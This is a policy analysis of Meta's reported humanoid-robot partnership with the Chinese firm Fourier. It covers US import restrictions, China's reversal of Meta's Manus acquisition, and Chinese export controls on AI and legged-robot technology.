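There are good reasons to think this will not happen. Neither company has published an agreement, and a contract to supply customized samples may not involve sharing technology in the legal sense. The bill also exempts countries outside the group of concern, and Meta would surely argue that this exemption protects an American company. A court or agency might agree, but the wording is not entirely clear. Meta would also have a strong incentive to end or restructure the partnership before the law took effect.

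The bill has not become law. Legis1 reports that a House subcommittee approved it by voice vote on September 1 and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. No vote seems to have followed.

The annual defense bill that the House passed on July 22 includes parts of the same idea. Moolenaar's Select Committee on China says in *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026) that the bill would make the Pentagon start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide. Cleary Trade Watch describes a section that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, though that would hardly affect a robot meant for kitchens. That section is also called the GUARD Act, but here the letters stand for "Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment".

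The Pentagon's list of companies with suspected Chinese military ties, which includes Unitree, is a separate measure. It is probably the list that Congress required in the defense act for 2021. A listing mainly restricts what the Pentagon itself can buy. It does not stop American consumers from buying a company's products, but it does damage the company's reputation. The Pentagon also decides on Conditional Approvals for robots.

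Fourier does not seem to be on any US list of this kind. The Covered List the FCC published on July 28 includes Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies, but not Fourier. The main coverage of Max doesn't mention Fourier being on the Pentagon's list or the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Journalists would probably have mentioned a listing because the partnership is politically sensitive, but that is weaker evidence than checking the lists. The government could still add Fourier later, particularly if the partnership with Meta draws attention to it.

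### The security case and its critics

The case for restricting Chinese robots is strongest for robots in homes. Someone who took control of a humanoid could move it as well as watch and listen through it. The robotics adviser Robert Little recalls in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) that researchers found a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in Unitree robots and later discovered that some models were sending data to servers in China without their owners' knowledge.

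Supporters also argue that it is easier to act early. In testimony for a trade group on July 22, Robbins (2026) compared robots to drones. By the time the United States restricted Chinese drones, he said, one Chinese manufacturer accounted for 96 percent of those detected in American airspace. He added that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Under such a law, Fourier could be forced to comply with an order even if it had good intentions.

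Some supporters have a commercial interest. Evan Beard, who called the FCC's decision one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern US history, runs Standard Bots, an American robot manufacturer. Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, endorsed the GUARD Act. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* defends the ban mainly on security grounds but also welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates for American companies. The security concerns may still be valid, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who do not sell competing robots.

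The FCC's test addresses the supply-chain risk much better than the cybersecurity risk. Counting the cost of American parts makes sense if the worry is that China could cut off supplies. But an American-built robot can pass the test even if a Chinese company writes its software and stores its videos, because the software's origin matters only in applications for Conditional Approval. A German robot fails even if its security is excellent. The rule also allows models that were already authorized to stay on sale, whatever their flaws.

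Max would be an unusual case because the reports suggest a Chinese body running at least some American software. If Meta controlled the robot's internet connection and approved every update, Fourier could not easily watch through its cameras. The remaining risk would be a hidden flaw in the small computers that run the motors. Meta could keep those computers off the internet and inspect their code, but it is very hard to prove that a chip has no hidden functions. The Pentagon could consider such precautions when reviewing an application, but they are not part of the basic test.

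Critics worry more about the ban's effect on American robotics. Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, told Demaitre that it could cut startups and researchers off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. He noted that years of restrictions on Chinese drones have not produced a competitive American maker of mass-market consumer drones, and that the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023.

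Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis expects the ban to do little short-term harm to Chinese companies, most of which had not yet entered the US market. He thinks it may instead hinder American companies that want to produce robots in China. Meta would be one of those companies if it tried to turn Max into a product manufactured by Fourier.

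## How was the partnership received in the United States and China?

A Chinese state newspaper welcomed the partnership as evidence that the American and Chinese robot industries need each other. Writers in the United States and Europe were more interested in the robot and Meta's motives. Beijing's power over such projects got little attention, although China had already forced Meta to give up the AI company Manus. China also announced export controls on robot technology on November 30, 2026.

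### Reaction in China

The most detailed Chinese comment on the partnership is the Global Times article by Liu and Tao. They use the news to argue against decoupling, the deliberate separation of two countries' industries. They attribute this view to "Chinese experts" but quote only one, Chen Jing.

Chen expects Chinese robot makers to become both contract manufacturers and research partners for American AI companies, because each side has strengths the other lacks. He concludes that decoupling is "simply unrealistic".

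His premises show only that separating the two industries would be expensive, and governments sometimes accept high costs for security. The FCC had stopped authorizing new foreign-made humanoids three months before he spoke.

Global Times also defends China's own restrictions. In October, its article *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported Chinese analysts' view that such controls are necessary to keep core technologies from leaving the country. This is compatible with opposing decoupling if trade continues under license, but cooperation then depends on officials as well as companies.

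Chinese business outlets were more matter-of-fact. The headline of a brief in TMTPost (钛媒体) described Fourier as helping Meta build a physical form for Muse, which implies that the American company supplies the brain and the Chinese one the body. Phoenix's technology desk was more skeptical and reported the news in the context of Fourier's difficulty raising money.

It is unclear who would profit from dividing the work into brain and body. If humanoid bodies continue to become more alike, Meta could replace Fourier more easily than Fourier could replace Meta. But a company that makes good hands cheaply may be harder to replace than one that makes an ordinary torso.

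### Reaction in the United States and Europe

Most Western technology writers treated Max as a story about Meta. Chen, at Engadget, emphasized household chores, and TechRadar's columnist suspected that the robot was a way to sell AI subscriptions. Sandle placed Max in a tradition of imagined household robots dating back to the cartoon *The Jetsons*.

The most open unease about China appeared in a Hungarian headline from PCWPlus, which translates as "It's not a reassuring thought that Zuckerberg is making humanoid robots with the Chinese." The article's opening summarizes The Information's report without explaining the worry.

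The main accounts of Max do not seem to quote any robotics researchers or security specialists from outside China on the partnership. In July, Robert Little raised concerns about hidden access to Chinese robots made by Unitree. Those concerns are a reason to inspect Max carefully, but not evidence of a flaw in it.

These accounts also do not seem to quote any member of Congress or other US official about Meta and Fourier, though officials may have commented elsewhere. The FCC's decision and the GUARD Act both came before the news about Max, so neither was a response to it.

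### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Butterfly Effect, a startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. After a $75 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let the company avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies.

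Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion on December 29, 2025, and Chinese authorities soon began an investigation. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, then ordered Meta to reverse the purchase on national security grounds. The order probably came in late April or early May, since *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) dates it to more than three months before August 11. China Money Network sees the order as part of an effort to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property.

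Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June 12, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On August 11, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. It said it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day of the purchase, and gave them until August 23 to back it up.

The founders were back in charge of Manus by early September, but it was still unclear who would own it. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about the Chinese technology company Tencent becoming its largest shareholder. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the reversal "rare", so this case is weak evidence of how often Beijing would reverse other deals.

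If the reported dates are right, Meta was building Max in Shanghai while it was still separating from Manus. Its managers therefore knew how strongly Beijing might intervene and worked with a Chinese company anyway. They may have reasoned that China objected to American ownership of Chinese AI but would not mind a Chinese manufacturer selling robots to an American company. Nobody has reported that Meta owns any part of Fourier.

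Beijing could block Fourier's partnership with Meta more easily than it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus had already moved abroad and the purchase was complete, while Fourier is still in Shanghai and has shareholders linked to the local government. The Manus case also makes it much riskier for Meta to buy Fourier, even if Fourier needed money enough to sell.

### The October draft on AI technology

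On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalog of those it bans or restricts from export. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15, and China had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

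The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licenses for the other 26. The prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code, as well as the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a license.

The ministry left several common ways of selling AI abroad out of its export restrictions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that running a lightweight version on a local device would not count as one. This could matter for a robot with a small Chinese model on its onboard computer.

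While the catalog is in draft, companies have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. This duty took effect on October 16 and includes exports that had begun but were not complete. It applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control while it owns the technology.

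The ministry can also require registration in other cases. Companies have to name the recipient and country, and describe the technology, its purpose and its expected price.

Registration can be quick. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television reported on October 22, six days after the rule began, that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who noted that export controls do not usually amount to a ban, and the trade lawyer Ting Peng, who warned that registration could also affect investments and corporate deals.

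Joint robot development could fall under the draft, but robot bodies probably do not. The announcement does not mention robots and leaves the technical details to an annex. In a question-and-answer statement that Phoenix republished, the ministry also excluded products made with the listed technologies. Fourier may have nothing to register if it only builds bodies, but it would have to register if it licenses a listed AI model or agent to Meta, even if work on Max 2 was already under way.

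Under the draft, joint research that uses "overseas resources" would receive a license almost immediately. It is unclear whether this would help Meta and Fourier. A project at Meta's California laboratories would seem to qualify, but Max was reportedly a project in a Shanghai factory. Meta's money and engineers might count as overseas resources, but the ministry's explanation leaves this unclear.

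### The November controls on legged robots

The rules China announced on November 30 are far more relevant to Max. Announcement No. 63 (2026) from the Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration requires export licenses for certain legged robots, joints, software and technical knowledge starting December 29.

A legged robot needs a license if it meets any one of several conditions, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with its battery and rated load, reaching 20 kilometers per hour, traveling 15 kilometers on one charge, or climbing an obstacle 30 centimeters high. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be joined to form a controlled robot. This exemption should cover Max as a complete machine.

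However, the exemption applies only to hardware. The announcement separately controls software and know-how specially designed for "all types" of legged robots, a phrase that most naturally includes humanoids. The table applies the rules to what Fourier might provide. Its third column is an inference from the text, since no official seems to have ruled on Max.

| What Fourier might provide | Relevant rule | License from December 29? |
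|---|---|---|
| A complete Max | Exemption for two-legged robots | Probably not |
| Spare joints for Max | Covers only joints specially designed for controlled robots | Probably not |
| Designs or know-how for its hands | Lists dexterous-hand technology | Probably |
| A robot operating system or a system for collecting training data | Lists both kinds of software | Probably |
| Motion-control know-how for a product | Exempts only basic research | Probably |

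Even strong joints could fall outside the hardware rule, which covers only those that produce more than 200 newton-meters of torque and more than 100 newton-meters per kilogram of their own weight. The most powerful joint in Fourier's GR-2 produces 380 newton-meters, and a joint that strong would exceed both limits only if it weighed less than 3.8 kilograms. The rule also requires that the joint be specially designed for a controlled robot, so one made for an exempt humanoid should not count.

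Meta reportedly wants Max 2 to have better hands and sensors that help with stairs, and the list of controlled know-how includes dexterous hands, several kinds of sensor technology, and the control of movement. Fourier could probably ship a finished Max 2 without a license, but it would probably have to apply for one to show Meta how to make the hands.

Working in Shanghai would not necessarily avoid the rule. China's Export Control Law also covers Chinese companies that provide controlled items to foreign organizations and individuals, so explaining a design to a visiting Meta engineer could count as an export. The exemption for basic research is unlikely to help much, because Meta reportedly hopes the work will lead to a consumer product.

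The official reason for the controls is military. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who mentioned reconnaissance and bomb disposal and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that Beijing may also intend to use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains as leverage.

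The details partly support both explanations. Speed, range and tolerance of extreme temperatures matter more to an army than to a family, and a government that wanted to put pressure on foreign buyers of humanoids would be unlikely to exempt most humanoids. But the controls on know-how apply to all legged robots, not just heavy or fast ones, which would suit a government that wants to export robots but not the knowledge of how to make them.

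### Older rules on components

The export licensing that China introduced for rare-earth magnets in April 2025 also covers several rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers add these two to magnets so that motors keep their strength when hot.

The 2025 rule lists materials and magnets, not finished motors or robots. Buying complete bodies from Fourier could therefore spare Meta some of the paperwork that a company importing magnets for its own motors would face, but Meta would still depend on China to allow the robots to be exported.

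### Mutual need or dangerous dependence?

Opponents and supporters of decoupling largely agree on the facts. Chen Jing and the US government both say American companies rely on Chinese robot hardware. Chen sees this as a reason to cooperate, while the government said in its July determination that relying on foreign-made robots is dangerous if the supply fails.

People on both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Global Times is owned by the Chinese Communist Party, and China benefits if American companies keep buying its robots. Fourier would gain prestige from a famous customer, and Meta has a commercial reason to keep its access to cheap parts. American robot makers would face less competition if Washington kept Chinese machines out. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but Chen's forecast that decoupling will fail and American manufacturers' praise for the ban both need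 support from people with less at stake.

Neither company seems to depend heavily on the other yet. If the partnership ended, Meta would lose some months of work and the use of a few prototypes. Fourier would lose an arrangement that was unlikely to bring it much steady income, according to unnamed industry sources who spoke to Phoenix.

Meta's dependence on Fourier would become much more serious if it tried to sell Max for use in American homes. The FCC's restrictions would push Meta to move production to the United States, where it would need the designs and know-how behind Fourier's hands and joints. China's new rules control both, and Beijing could block their export.

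Meta could avoid this by designing the difficult parts itself, and it has engineers who could do so. But if its new hardware staff in Shenzhen designed a hand, sending the drawings to California might also require a Chinese license.
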